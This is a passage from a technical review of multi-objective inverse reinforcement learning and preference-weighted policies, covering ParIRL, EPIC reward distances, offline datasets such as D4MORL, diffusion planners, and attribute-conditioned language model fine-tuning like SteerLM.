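Here r̃ is the inferred reward. If exp(r̃) is 0.6 and the policy takes the action with probability 0.2, D is 0.75. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to r̃ − log π(a|s). This rewards the policy for choosing actions that look like the expert's and for keeping some randomness. When the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's actions from the expert's, D is ½ everywhere and r̃ equals log π(a|s). Rolland and colleagues' formula gives the same reward when v = 0 and λ = 1, but many other rewards fit the same behaviour.

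After this first step there are two rewards, r̃₁ and r̃₂, and two policies. ParIRL then works inwards from both ends:

1. Copy the first reward and policy as a starting point.
2. Continue the adversarial training, with data from both of the previous policies as the expert data.
3. Penalise the new reward if its distances from r̃₁ and r̃₂ differ from two target values.
4. Do the same from the other end, then repeat the procedure with the two new rewards.

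The penalty is 9 × Σⱼ(εⱼ − d(r̃, r̃ⱼ))², where d is the distance between two rewards and εⱼ is the target distance between the new reward r̃ and the previous reward r̃ⱼ. By the triangle inequality, the distances from the new reward to r̃₁ and r̃₂ must add up to at least the distance between r̃₁ and r̃₂. Kim and colleagues set the sum of the targets to this minimum and make one target small. If the previous rewards are 0.5 apart, the targets might be 0.05 and 0.45, which places the new reward between them and close to one. Each step adds two policies, so the 11 steps in their larger tasks give 22 policies.

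The method includes the penalty because training on mixtures of the two datasets leads to the same averaging as pooled cloning. Starting each search from a neighbouring policy also saves time. Kim and colleagues report that their method used 13–25% as many training steps as the other inverse reinforcement learning methods.

### The distance between rewards

The 2020 paper *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced EPIC, which ParIRL uses to measure the distance between rewards. EPIC removes potential shaping from both rewards, then calculates their correlation ρ over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance, because the correlation divides each reward by its standard deviation. This solves the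 problem of scale, but the division sets an exchange rate of its own.

The targets cannot be met exactly with EPIC. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) shows that the EPIC distance between two rewards is half the straight-line distance between them after standardising, which places each reward on a sphere. The distances from a point halfway along the arc to its two endpoints therefore add up to slightly more than the distance between the endpoints. For uncorrelated rewards, the halfway blend is 0.383 from each, a total of 0.765 against a target of 0.707. The penalty still pulls the new reward towards a blend of the first two, so ParIRL should have the same limitation as any other blend. We would expect it to find B and little else from owners with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

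The choice of distance affects ParIRL's performance. On a simulated running robot, ParIRL reached a hypervolume of 4.97 with EPIC, 4.02 with plain correlation and 3.37 with the mean squared difference between rewards. On a four-legged robot moving in two directions, the figures were 5.37, 4.96 and 2.28. Without the step-by-step search, hypervolume fell to 4.17 on the running robot and 4.10 on the four-legged one.

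However, EPIC has a practical weakness. To remove shaping, it averages over randomly drawn states and actions, and ParIRL draws 512 of each independently. Independent draws can pair two states that no action connects, and the reward has not been trained on such pairs. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) finds that EPIC is highly sensitive to transitions missing from the sample and can become unreliable when many are missing.

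### What the regret bound guarantees

Kim and colleagues also bound the regret of a learned policy, meaning the return a user loses by having the best policy for the inferred reward r̃ instead of the best one for their true reward r. With two objectives, the bound is

regret ≤ 32K‖r‖₂ [ω₁d(r̃, r̃₁) + ω₂d(r̃, r̃₂) + (L/K)Δ], with K = α/(1 − γ) and α ≥ 2.

Here, ω₁ and ω₂ are the user's weights, ‖r‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the reward, and L limits how sharply rewards can change. Δ measures the mismatch between the transitions that occur under the policy and those used to calculate the distances.

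The proof writes the user's reward as ω₁r̃₁ + ω₂r̃₂, so that the regret splits into one part for each r̃ᵢ. Since no policy can score higher on r̃ᵢ than the best policy for r̃ᵢ, the proof can then apply the regret bound for EPIC to each part.

The first step contains the strongest assumption. Kim and colleagues define the user's reward as a weighted sum of the true objectives, but the proof uses the experts' inferred rewards instead. This substitution is nearly right if each expert cares almost entirely about one objective. If the owners' weights on speed are 0.4 and 0.6, the proof covers only users whose weight lies between those values. A user with a weight of 0.9 gets no guarantee, although the problem definition includes them.

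The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.9 and α = 2, K is 20 and the factor 32K is 640. Suppose the two inferred rewards are uncorrelated and equally variable, the user weights them equally, and the learner finds that user's reward exactly, so the regret is zero. The learned reward is still 0.383 from each expert's, so the bound is at least 245‖r‖₂, whereas a run that earned ‖r‖₂ at every step would return only 10‖r‖₂. The bound is tightest near the experts and loosest for the policies in the middle, which nobody demonstrated.

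*STARC* (2023) raises a more general objection. EPIC bounds one form of regret, but the paper proves that it does not bound the return lost relative to the total we could have gained, which is usually what matters. It also shows that two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance. So ParIRL's penalty is better understood as a useful rule for spacing out the rewards than as a guarantee about the resulting policies.

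### One policy, with labels by rank

In its second phase, ParIRL trains a single weight-conditioned policy on data from all the policies it has found. The new policy is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from examples. To choose an action, it starts from random numbers and removes noise over 50 steps, guided by the current state and the weight the user has set.

Each training policy needs a weight as its label, but ParIRL has only estimated rewards, and the weights for which its policies are best are unknown. Kim and colleagues put the policies in order and space the labels evenly from 0 to 1. A label of 0.5 therefore marks the halfway point in that order and doesn't mean that speed and safety count equally.

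Rank labels can differ from the true preference weights. Suppose a learner finds policies D, C, B and A and labels them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in order of their emphasis on speed. An owner who sets the weight to 1/3 gets C. But with true weights of 1/3 on speed and 2/3 on safety, D scores 7.0 and C only 6.67, so D would have been the better policy for this owner. Rank labels let the user adjust the trade-off in the right direction, but the settings don't specify how much safety the user would give up for a given gain in speed.

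### How well ParIRL worked

Kim and colleagues tested ParIRL on a simple car task and four simulated robot tasks with two objectives each, usually speed and energy saving, and on a car task with three objectives. A multi-objective reinforcement learning program with access to the true rewards generated the expert data, and its full set of policies served as the "oracle". The table lists average hypervolumes over three random seeds. AIRL, trained on mixtures of the two datasets, was the strongest baseline overall.

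| Task | AIRL | ParIRL | ParIRL with diffusion model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5.01 | 5.37 | 5.89 | 6.06 |
| Swimmer | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.96 | 5.60 |
| Cheetah | 4.25 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.09 |
| Ant | 4.08 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 6.30 |
| Ant, two directions | 4.49 | 5.37 | 5.61 | 6.78 |
| Car, three objectives | 1.88 | 1.87 | 2.79 | 2.89 |

On the five tasks with two objectives, ParIRL's hypervolume was on average 15.6% higher than AIRL's, and its sparsity was 80.4% lower. Adding the diffusion model raised these differences to 23.7% and 98.2%. The full method came within 9.8% of the oracle on average, but the gap was 21% on Ant. On Cheetah the full method beat the oracle, so the oracle had not found the whole front. With three objectives, the step-by-step search did no better than AIRL, and the whole improvement came from the diffusion model.

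Part of the advantage may come from the scoring. Before calculating hypervolume and sparsity, Kim and colleagues excluded policies whose results were out of order, such as one that was trained to favour speed more than its neighbour but turned out slower. The rule makes sense for a controller that users have to steer, but it penalises methods that produce more out-of-order policies, since removing a policy can lower hypervolume but never raise it.

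The baselines' policies probably traded one objective against the other less consistently than ParIRL's. Kim and colleagues also report a coherence score, which is the share of policy pairs in which the policy that is better on the first objective is no better on the second. Policies A to D would score 1, and adding E would lower the score to 0.9. On the two-objective tasks, ParIRL scored between 0.92 and 0.99, and AIRL between 0.70 and 0.91.

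All the baselines imitated mixtures of the two datasets. None trained policies on different weighted averages of the two rewards that AIRL had inferred, which would be the most direct test of whether the recursive search is needed. The experts were programs that optimised the true rewards, so the tests do not show how well ParIRL works on demonstrations from inconsistent people.

Kim and colleagues also tested ParIRL in CARLA, a driving simulator. One dataset came from a "comfort" driver that stayed in its lane and drove slowly, and the other from a "sport" driver that accelerated and overtook. ParIRL produced drivers in between, including one that kept a moderate speed and changed lanes once, while the sport driver changed lanes twice. This shows that the method can produce recognisable intermediate styles from camera images and laser scans, but the paper gives no hypervolume for this test.

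The two CARLA experts were also the same rule-based driver with different maximum speeds. The method assumes that each expert is optimal for some weighting of speed and energy, but nothing establishes that either was.

### Making the experts agree on the objectives

ParIRL gives each expert a separate reward and searches between these rewards. *Learning From Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning (MOIQ), which instead infers a reward vector for each expert and penalises differences between the vectors. The idea is that all the experts mean the same thing by speed and safety and differ only in how they weight them. A shared vector can then serve users whose weights differ from every demonstrator's.

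If the experts' weights are known, this can recover objectives that ParIRL's blends would miss. With the owners at 0.4 and 0.6, the two scalar rewards are r₁ = 0.4 × speed + 0.6 × safety and r₂ = 0.6 × speed + 0.4 × safety. Solving for the objectives gives

speed = 3r₂ − 2r₁ and safety = 3r₁ − 2r₂.

A learner with these two formulas can train policies for any weights, including those for which A and D are best. But the formulas amplify errors in r₁ and r₂. If each is wrong by up to 0.1, the estimate of speed can be wrong by up to 0.5. Demonstrators whose weights are far apart help here too. With owners at 0.1 and 0.9, the formula becomes speed = 1.125r₂ − 0.125r₁, and the same errors add up to at most 0.125.

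The labels that state each expert's weights fix the objectives. Agreement between the experts' reward vectors alone leaves them ambiguous, because if every vector changes from r to Mr, the vectors still agree perfectly and the penalty is still zero. Requiring the weights to sum to one does not remove enough of the ambiguity either, because the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the second row of the earlier table also sum to one.

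MOIQ has a second network that predicts the weights behind unlabelled trajectories. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that it performs competitively with few or noisy labels, and close to the experts' level when every demonstration is labelled. This fits the argument above, although more and better labels would help most methods.

### Inferring weights from noisy comparisons

Other work replaces demonstrations with comparisons. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, model a person who compares two policies and usually, but not always, picks the one with the higher weighted return. The probability of preferring policy i to policy j is

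1 / (1 + exp(−η w·(J(πᵢ) − J(πⱼ)))),

where a larger η means fewer mistakes. An owner with a weight of 0.3 on speed scores B at 6.6 and D at 7.3, so with η = 1 this owner would choose B about one time in three. The mistakes are informative. A perfectly consistent owner reveals only which policy scores higher, whereas the frequency of mistakes also shows by how much.

Cherukuri and Lala prove that the number of comparisons needed to estimate the weights within an error ε grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of objectives, so halving the error takes four times as many. The compared policies must also differ in enough ways. If every pair differed only in speed, the answers would contain no information about the weight on safety.

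Cherukuri and Lala's algorithm estimates only the weights. It takes the return vectors of the compared policies as given, so it assumes the objectives are already known, even though they describe the goal as recovering a hidden reward vector. If the return vectors were multiplied by M, the estimated weights would adjust and fit the answers equally well.

Their tests are small. In a thermostat task with three temperatures and three actions, the true weights on energy and comfort were 0.3 and 0.7, and the average estimate was 0.232 and 0.768. At the estimated weights, a point of energy is worth 0.30 points of comfort, compared with 0.43 at the true weights. Over ten seeds, their method had an average error of 0.136, compared with 0.139 for ordinary logistic regression, which estimates a single set of weights. The main benefit of their method was returning several policies around the estimate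 instead of one.

### Shared limits and individual priorities

Experts who disagree about priorities may still obey the same rules. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents MOCI, a method meant to separate the shared rules from the differing priorities. Its inputs are a shuffled set of unlabelled trajectories, the features, and the number of expert types. It assumes that a few types of expert produced the trajectories, each with its own weights, and that some states are forbidden to all of them.

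MOCI assumes that an expert chooses a permitted trajectory with probability proportional to exp(w·φ), where φ lists the trajectory's total features. It repeatedly estimates how likely each type of expert is to have produced each trajectory, adjusts each type's weights until the expected features match the observed ones, and marks a state that no expert visited as forbidden if doing so makes the observed trajectories sufficiently more probable.

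This last step can mistake a lack of data for a rule. Suppose four routes are equally good, so each has a probability of 1/4, and we have only one trajectory. Forbidding one of the unused routes raises the probability of the observed route to 1/3 and its log-likelihood by 0.29. MOCI's tests of one and two types used a threshold of 0.05, so the method would forbid all three unused routes, one by one. The gain is an average per trajectory, so it would be just as large with a thousand trajectories along the same route, even though the conclusion would then be far more reasonable.

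The paper's own grid test shows the same error. Ten trajectories came from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, and water was forbidden to both. MOCI learned the opposite preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden several ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert.

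However, separating the types contributed little to that result. Over 50 random datasets, MOCI had an error of 0.023 when it assumed two types and 0.027 when it assumed one, and this difference was smaller than the variation between datasets.

False constraints are especially harmful for trade-offs that nobody demonstrated. If neither of two drivers ever took the motorway, MOCI may infer a constraint that forbids it. A user who wants to drive like one of them, but would need the motorway to do so, then can't make it available by changing the preference weights.

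## Training one policy that takes weights as input

A user who sets preference weights with a slider needs a single policy that covers the whole range of weights. ParIRL builds this policy from the policies it has already found, but most other work directly trains one policy that takes the weights as input.

### What enters the network

A weight-conditioned policy, π(a|s,w), is usually a neural network that takes both the state and the weights as input. In the driving example, the inputs are the car's sensor readings and one extra number, the weight on speed.

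If each demonstration comes with its demonstrator's weights, the network can learn by behavioural cloning. Training minimises

L = −Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ,wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight vector attached to record i. The extra input removes the conflict that spoils pooled cloning. When a hurried and a careful driver act differently in the same state, the network can match both, because their records have different weights. This loss uses no rewards.

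With linear weights, there is good reason to expect sensible behaviour at weights not used in training. The difference between two policies' scores is a straight-line function of w, so if D is best at weights of 0.1 and 0.3, it is also best at every weight in between. Switching policies at slightly the wrong weight also lowers the score only a little. A network that still drives like D at 0.38, just past the switch to B, scores 6.58 instead of 6.76.

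However, a network's output tends to change gradually with its inputs, while the best policy changes abruptly at some preference weights. Near those weights, the network may blend D's actions with B's. If D waits at a junction where B pulls out briskly, a blend that pulls out slowly could be worse than either.

### A training step

When rewards are available, the policy can learn by trial and error. The program also trains a critic, a second network Q(s,a,w) that predicts the return on each objective if the agent takes action a and then follows the policy for w. A typical step goes as follows:

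1. Draw weights w at random and keep them for a whole episode.
2. Let the policy act with w as an input, and store the states, actions and reward vectors.
3. Adjust the critic to reduce ‖r + γQ(s′,a′,w) − Q(s,a,w)‖², where s′ is the next state and a′ the policy's action there.
4. Adjust the policy so that actions with a higher w·Q(s,a,w) become more likely.

Suppose the critic predicts (9, 2) for accelerating towards an amber light and (5, 7) for braking. At a weight of 0.3 on speed, the weighted sums are 4.1 and 6.4, so the step makes braking more likely. At 0.8 they are 7.6 and 5.4, so the step makes accelerating more likely.

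The stored rewards do not depend on w, so one record can train the policy for many weights. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises algorithms that use data only for the weights used to collect it, and relabels stored data with other weights. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses one weight vector throughout each episode but draws new ones at each update.

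Yang and colleagues also use what the network has learned at one weight to update it at others. When their algorithm updates the critic for w, it searches the values learned for all the sampled weights and uses whichever scores highest under w. If the network has found B at a weight of 0.5 but still predicts D's returns at 0.4, the update at 0.4 can use B's score of 6.8 instead of D's 6.4.

### Which weights to train on

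The distribution used to draw weights in step 1 determines how often the policy trains on each trade-off. Most methods use a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to one. With all its parameters at 1, every combination of weights is equally likely, so the switching weights of 4/11 and 5/7 determine the share of episodes in which each driving policy is best. Raising the parameters equally concentrates the draws around equal weights, and lowering them equally pushes the draws towards the extremes.

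| Sampling of the weight on speed | D | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, parameters (1, 1) | 36% | 35% | 29% |
| Concentrated, parameters (5, 5) | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Towards the extremes, parameters (0.5, 0.5) | 41% | 23% | 36% |

Concentrated sampling makes sense if most owners want a balance, but an owner who wants A then relies on a twelfth of the training. C gets no training under any of these distributions, because no linear weight selects it.

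Uniform sampling also rarely produces extreme weights when there are many objectives. With d objectives, the probability that a particular weight exceeds x is (1 − x)^(d−1), so it exceeds 0.9 in one draw out of ten with two objectives, but in one out of a million with seven. Some designers sample a setting they care about separately so that training covers it. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) replaces the random draw with exactly equal weights in a fixed share of cases.

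Adaptive methods change the distribution during training, but in different ways. *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning* (2024) moves it towards the weights that gave the best results in the previous round. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that samples around directions in which the policy is already competent. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, move it towards the weights on which the current policy performs worst. In their language-model experiments, parameters of (5, 5) were sufficient for one pair of objectives but collapsed the front for another, where (0.5, 0.5) recovered it. Their adaptive method produced the best front on most of their tasks.

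A low score does not always mean that a policy needs more training, though. Even a perfect driving controller scores lowest at the switch between D and B, where the best attainable score is 6.73. A method that samples where scores are lowest would keep sampling there even after the policy could not improve, whereas one that samples where scores fall furthest below the best attainable would not. Adapting the weights also made little difference on a simulated running robot, where *LEMUR* reached similar returns whether its weights were fixed, adapted during training or drawn uniformly at random at every update.

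### D4MORL and PEDA

Trial and error can be dangerous with a real car, so many researchers train on recorded data instead. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues released D4MORL, a collection of 1.8 million recorded runs on six simulated robot tasks. The demonstrators were policies from an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm, about 70 for a four-legged robot (Ant) and 2,445 for a hopping robot with three objectives. For each run, they drew preference weights, picked a matching policy and recorded up to 500 steps, including the reward vectors. The policies act normally in the "expert" data. For most of the "amateur" data, the researchers multiplied 65% of the actions by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65.

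They drew the weights in three ways. The widest distribution is uniform over the weights that the demonstrators could serve, which excludes, for example, a 100% weight on running for a robot that can only run by jumping. The medium and narrow versions draw the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution at random, then draw the weights from that distribution. The parameters are so large that the weights almost exactly match the ratio between them. With two objectives, the narrow version can only produce weights between about 1/3 and 2/3. Among the driving policies, weights in that range would select B in 98% of runs, D in 2% and A in none.

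PEDA, the family of methods that Zhu and colleagues trained on these data, adds a third input, a target return for each objective. During training, the target is the return collected over the rest of the recorded run, and the network learns to predict the recorded action. PEDA therefore needs recorded rewards as well as demonstrations. At deployment the target has to be realistic, since no recorded drive would match a target of (10, 10), so Zhu and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts suitable returns from the weights.

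The two versions are MODT(P), a transformer that processes the last 20 steps, and MORvS(P), a simpler network that uses only the current step. The next table gives average hypervolumes for the expert data with the widest spread of weights. The network in the first cloning column receives no weights.

| Task | Demonstrators | Cloning | Cloning with weights | MODT(P) | MORvS(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
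| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.32 | 0.84 | 4.88 | 6.21 | 6.41 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 2.09 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Hopper, three objectives (×10¹⁰) | 3.73 | 0.06 | 2.29 | 3.38 | 3.42 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 3.25 | 1.68 | 3.21 | 3.15 | 3.24 |
| Walker (×10⁶) | 5.21 | 0.07 | 3.74 | 4.89 | 5.14 |

Adding the weights as input greatly improves cloning. Adding target returns as well brings another large gain on every task except Swimmer, where cloning with weights already performs nearly as well as the demonstrators.

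For the tasks with two objectives, these scores come from 501 evenly spaced weights, few of which would exactly match a training weight. The training weights covered the same range, though, so this mostly tests whether the network can interpolate between nearby training weights. Drawing the training weights from the narrow distribution makes the test harder. On the running robot with amateur data, this lowered MODT(P)'s hypervolume from 5.69 million to 4.86 million and MORvS(P)'s from 5.77 million to 4.80 million. Both still beat the narrow set's demonstrators, who scored 4.21 million, so they extended the demonstrators' range of outcomes but did not recover the full range.

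### Recorded weights that do not match the behaviour

D4MORL records the weights that Zhu and colleagues drew, which may differ from those for which the chosen policy is best. They estimated each policy's weights from each objective's share of its total return, then matched each draw to the policy with the closest estimate. B's estimated weight on speed is 8/(8 + 6) = 0.57, and the estimates for A, C and D are 0.91, 0.33 and 0.09. A drawn weight of 0.3 would therefore select C, although D scores higher at that weight (7.3 against 6.8). A network that cloned the data perfectly would repeat this mistake. The estimates also depend on units, since doubling the speed scores raises B's to 0.73.

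Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic on the recorded rewards, without using recorded weights. A critic trained on fixed data may overrate actions absent from the data, so methods of this type add a cloning term that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations. The policy maximises w·Q − κL_bc, where L_bc measures the policy's distance from the recorded actions and κ sets the strength of the cloning term.

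With several demonstrators, this term pulls the policy towards the behaviour of people with other priorities. Lin and colleagues trained two policies on the same full dataset, one for each of two opposite extreme weights. The two policies earned nearly the same returns, and both did worse than the demonstrators. Performance improved as they removed runs whose weights were far from the target. Their method therefore estimates each run's weights, using the same share-of-return rule as D4MORL, and trains for each target weight only on runs with similar estimates.

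The best strength for the cloning term depends on w, because the data cover some compromises better than others. Lin and colleagues therefore treat cloning as one more objective with its own weight, b. The network receives the extended weights ((1 − b)w, b). With w = (0.6, 0.4) and b = 0.25, these are (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). Training covers many values of b. At deployment, the program keeps the user's w fixed, tries different values of b in three rounds of ten runs each, and moves b towards the values that earn a higher weighted return.

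On amateur data for Ant, the version built on a diffusion model reached a hypervolume of 6.15 million, compared with 5.81 million for MORvS(P). On expert data for Hopper, it reached 16.7 million and MORvS(P) reached 19.7 million, so the critic seems to help most when the demonstrations are flawed. Lin and colleagues also built datasets from demonstrators that all had the same fixed priority. In one of these datasets, for the running robot, the recorded runs had a hypervolume of 13.2 million, and their method reached 35.6 million. Cloning with estimated weights reached 11.7 million, because cloning cannot use the rewards to find better behaviour.

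To get these scores, Lin and colleagues tuned b separately for each of 101 test weights, which took about 3,000 extra runs per trained policy, whereas PEDA used none.

### Gaps in the data

Real records may lack whole ranges of weights. To study this, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MODULI*, made "shattered" and "narrow" versions of D4MORL. On a shattered dataset for the hopping robot, MORvS(P) left large gaps in the front where the training weights were missing.

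MODULI uses a diffusion model to plan a sequence of future states for the chosen weights and target returns. To handle weights missing from the data, Yuan and colleagues train an extra network, the slider, to learn how plans change with the weights. They start from weights that the data cover and use the slider to shift the plan step by step towards the missing ones. They report that this filled the gaps and extended the front, but the method assumes that plans keep changing in the same way where there are no data. If the data covered only weights on speed below 0.3, every recorded driver would behave like D, and the data would contain no change towards B's behaviour for the slider to learn.

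*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one policy across several control tasks, with an extra loss that teaches it to distinguish nearby weights. The policy generalised to unseen weights and adapted to new tasks from a few examples. The experiments do not separate how much of the gain across tasks comes from learning about trade-offs and how much from training on more data, a limitation stated in the paper.

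### Bringing in preferences only at use

Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, argue that people can rarely state exact weights for their past actions, so they remove weights from training. They first train a diffusion planner on all the recorded runs, then make one copy for each objective. Each copy learns from pairs of recorded stretches, labelled by which stretch earned more reward on that copy's objective. TORA uses rewards only to rank behaviour. It applies a user's weights when the planners run together, and a separate network converts the planned states into actions.

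Suppose p₀ is the distribution of recorded runs, and planner i favours runs with a high return Rᵢ while staying close to p₀. The best such planner has pᵢ ∝ p₀ exp(Rᵢ/β), where a larger β keeps it closer to the data. Because the weights sum to one,

p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ ∝ p₀ exp((w₁R₁ + w₂R₂)/β).

The right-hand side is the planner that training for w would have produced. Diffusion models work with the slope of the log-probability, so the product becomes a sum. TORA therefore adds the planners' noise predictions in proportion to the weights.

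Combining the planners can produce a compromise that neither would normally choose. If A, B and D are equally common in the data and β = 1, the speed planner chooses A 88% of the time and the safety planner chooses D 98% of the time, but combining them with equal weights chooses B 69% of the time. B must be in the data, because a run with zero probability under p₀ still has zero probability after multiplication. The formula is exact only for finished plans, so adding the predictions at the noisy intermediate steps is an approximation.

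On the D4MORL expert data, TORA scored 6.21 million on Ant, 5.16 million on Walker and 31,700 on Swimmer. These scores are within about 3% of those of MORvS(P), which had the weights during training. But TORA's weights have a less definite meaning, because the paired labels record which stretch was faster and not by how much. A weight of 0.5 therefore does not mean that a point of speed counts as much as a point of safety.

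Li, Mustafa and colleagues also tested TORA on six tasks with a safety limit. They tried several weights and kept the one with the highest reward within the limit. TORA met the limit on all six tasks, but in one drone task its normalised reward was only 0.16, compared with 0.60 for a method designed for safe control. A designer can add an objective to TORA later by training one more planner, without changing the others.

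### Tuning the weights after training

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues at Disney Research, 2025) used a weight-conditioned policy to make a simulated humanoid and a two-legged robot imitate human movement. The demonstrations were about nine hours of motion capture, which records poses but no motor commands, so the policy had no actions to clone. Instead, it learned by trial and error in simulation, with new weights drawn uniformly for each episode. Of the seven hand-written reward terms, six measure how closely the character follows the clip, for example with its upper body or its feet, and the seventh rewards smoothness.

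Training took about five days for each character. Engineers then spent about one day adjusting the weights on the physical robot until it could perform a double pirouette. With fixed weights, every adjustment would have required a new training run. The pirouette needed more weight on velocity at the start, to build up the spin, and more on smoothness at the end.

Alegre and colleagues also trained a higher-level policy to set the weights continuously. Its reward comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish simulated movement from the recordings. In simulation, this policy reduced the average joint error from 10.02 degrees with equal weights to 9.55 degrees. The improvement is modest, and the comparison did not include weights tuned by hand. Engineers can read and edit the weights the policy sets, whereas a policy trained directly on the discriminator's score would be much harder to inspect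 and adjust. When Alegre and colleagues trained one this way, it collapsed into a narrow range of behaviour.

A policy trained only for equal weights learned faster and earned more total reward at those weights than the policy that takes weights as input, although longer training might narrow the gap. Alegre and colleagues also report that none of 8,192 sampled weight settings produced a dominated result. This is weak evidence of quality, because with seven objectives, a policy avoids being dominated if it scores even slightly higher than each other policy on at least one objective.

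### When the policy ignores its weights

A network can often predict the next action fairly well from the state alone, so it may learn to make little use of the weights. Zhu and colleagues had this problem with their transformer, whose actions hardly depended on the weights when these were a separate item in its input sequence. They instead joined the weights to every state, action and target return.

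de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested whether standard scores detect this failure by comparing a weight-conditioned agent with two agents that received no weights. In a multiplayer battle game, one of the agents without weights had a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 0.37 for the weight-conditioned agent, and it also had the higher expected utility. It played the game better, but a user could not have steered it.

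They propose calculating the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. This correlation is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return. In the game Tetris, the weight-conditioned agent's correlations were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. In Snake, the correlation was 0.96 for avoiding death but −0.66 for another objective. Raising that objective's weight therefore tended to lower its return, which an average over the objectives could have hidden.

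With two objectives, raising the weight on speed never lowers the best policy's speed, so a negative correlation between the two is a clear sign of a fault. With three or more, as in Snake, the return on one objective can also depend on how the remaining weight is divided among the others. A fairer test would raise one weight while keeping the others in the same proportions.

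## Language models that learn weighted trade-offs from example answers

Language models learn to answer questions largely by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to predict each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is behavioural cloning, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the example.

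The examples come from writers with different priorities, so they pose the same problem as pooled demonstrations. One writer might answer a medical question in full, while another tells the reader to see a doctor. Adding each writer's weights to the input would let the model tell the writers apart, but example answers rarely come with weights. Developers can instead score each finished answer on several attributes, put the scores in the input, and train the model to write answers that match them. PEDA uses target returns in the same way for robots.

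### SteerLM

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, applied this idea at the chip company NVIDIA. They started from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human ratings on 13 attributes. They kept seven (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. The method has four steps:

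1. Train a model to predict the seven scores from a prompt and an answer.
2. Use it to score all the training answers, including those from a second dataset without such ratings.
3. Fine-tune a language model on the answers, with the prompt and the scores as input.
4. Ask this model for answers of the highest quality, score what it writes, and fine-tune it again on those answers and scores.

The scores let the model learn from poor answers without imitating them when it is used. An AI judge gave a model fine-tuned on Open Assistant without scores 79.7% of the marks it gave ChatGPT-3.5. The figure was 96.2% for a model fine-tuned with the human ratings in its input and then asked for top quality. Replacing the human ratings with predicted ones added another 4.6 points, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the predictions evening out differences between strict and lenient raters.

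They also tested whether the controls worked. On 100 prompts from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, average toxicity was 0.063 at a toxicity setting of 0, 0.086 at 3, 0.096 at 6 and 0.104 at 9. Toxicity rose with each step, as intended, but more than half of the increase came between 0 and 3. Humour changed less gradually. At humour settings up to 6, the model responded to a request for a joke by saying it knew none, and at 9 it told one.

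These tests changed one attribute at a time, which *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) describes as usual in research on fine-grained control, so they don't show what happens when two requests conflict. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that nothing in the original SteerLM method explicitly forces answers to match the requested scores. The revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several answers from the trained model, then trains it towards those that best fit the request according to a scoring model. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a modified SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is.

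### From weights to target scores

SteerLM's users request scores directly. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted users to set preference weights instead. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on answers scored for attributes including harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The scores came from existing reward models, which are networks trained to rate text. They rescaled the scores for each attribute to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then wrote them into the prompt to one decimal place.

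Since the model has learned to respond to scores, a program must translate the user's weights into target scores. The target for attribute i is

Rᵢ = rᵢᵐⁱⁿ + zᵢ(rᵢᵐᵃˣ − rᵢᵐⁱⁿ),

where rᵢᵐⁱⁿ and rᵢᵐᵃˣ are the lowest and highest scores in the training data and zᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how far up the range to aim. Yang, Pan and colleagues compare three rules for N attributes:

- **Linear:** zᵢ = wᵢ.
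- **Circular:** zᵢ = wᵢ/√(Σⱼwⱼ²).
- **Square:** zᵢ = 1 if wᵢ is at least 1/N, and zᵢ = Nwᵢ otherwise.

The circular rule assumes that, after rescaling, the best attainable scores for two attributes form a quarter circle, and it picks the point with the highest weighted sum. The square rule assumes that every attribute can reach its maximum at once, so the best request would be the maximum on everything, whatever the weights. To make the weights affect the request, the researchers lower the target for any attribute whose weight is below average. None of the three rules uses the real Pareto front.

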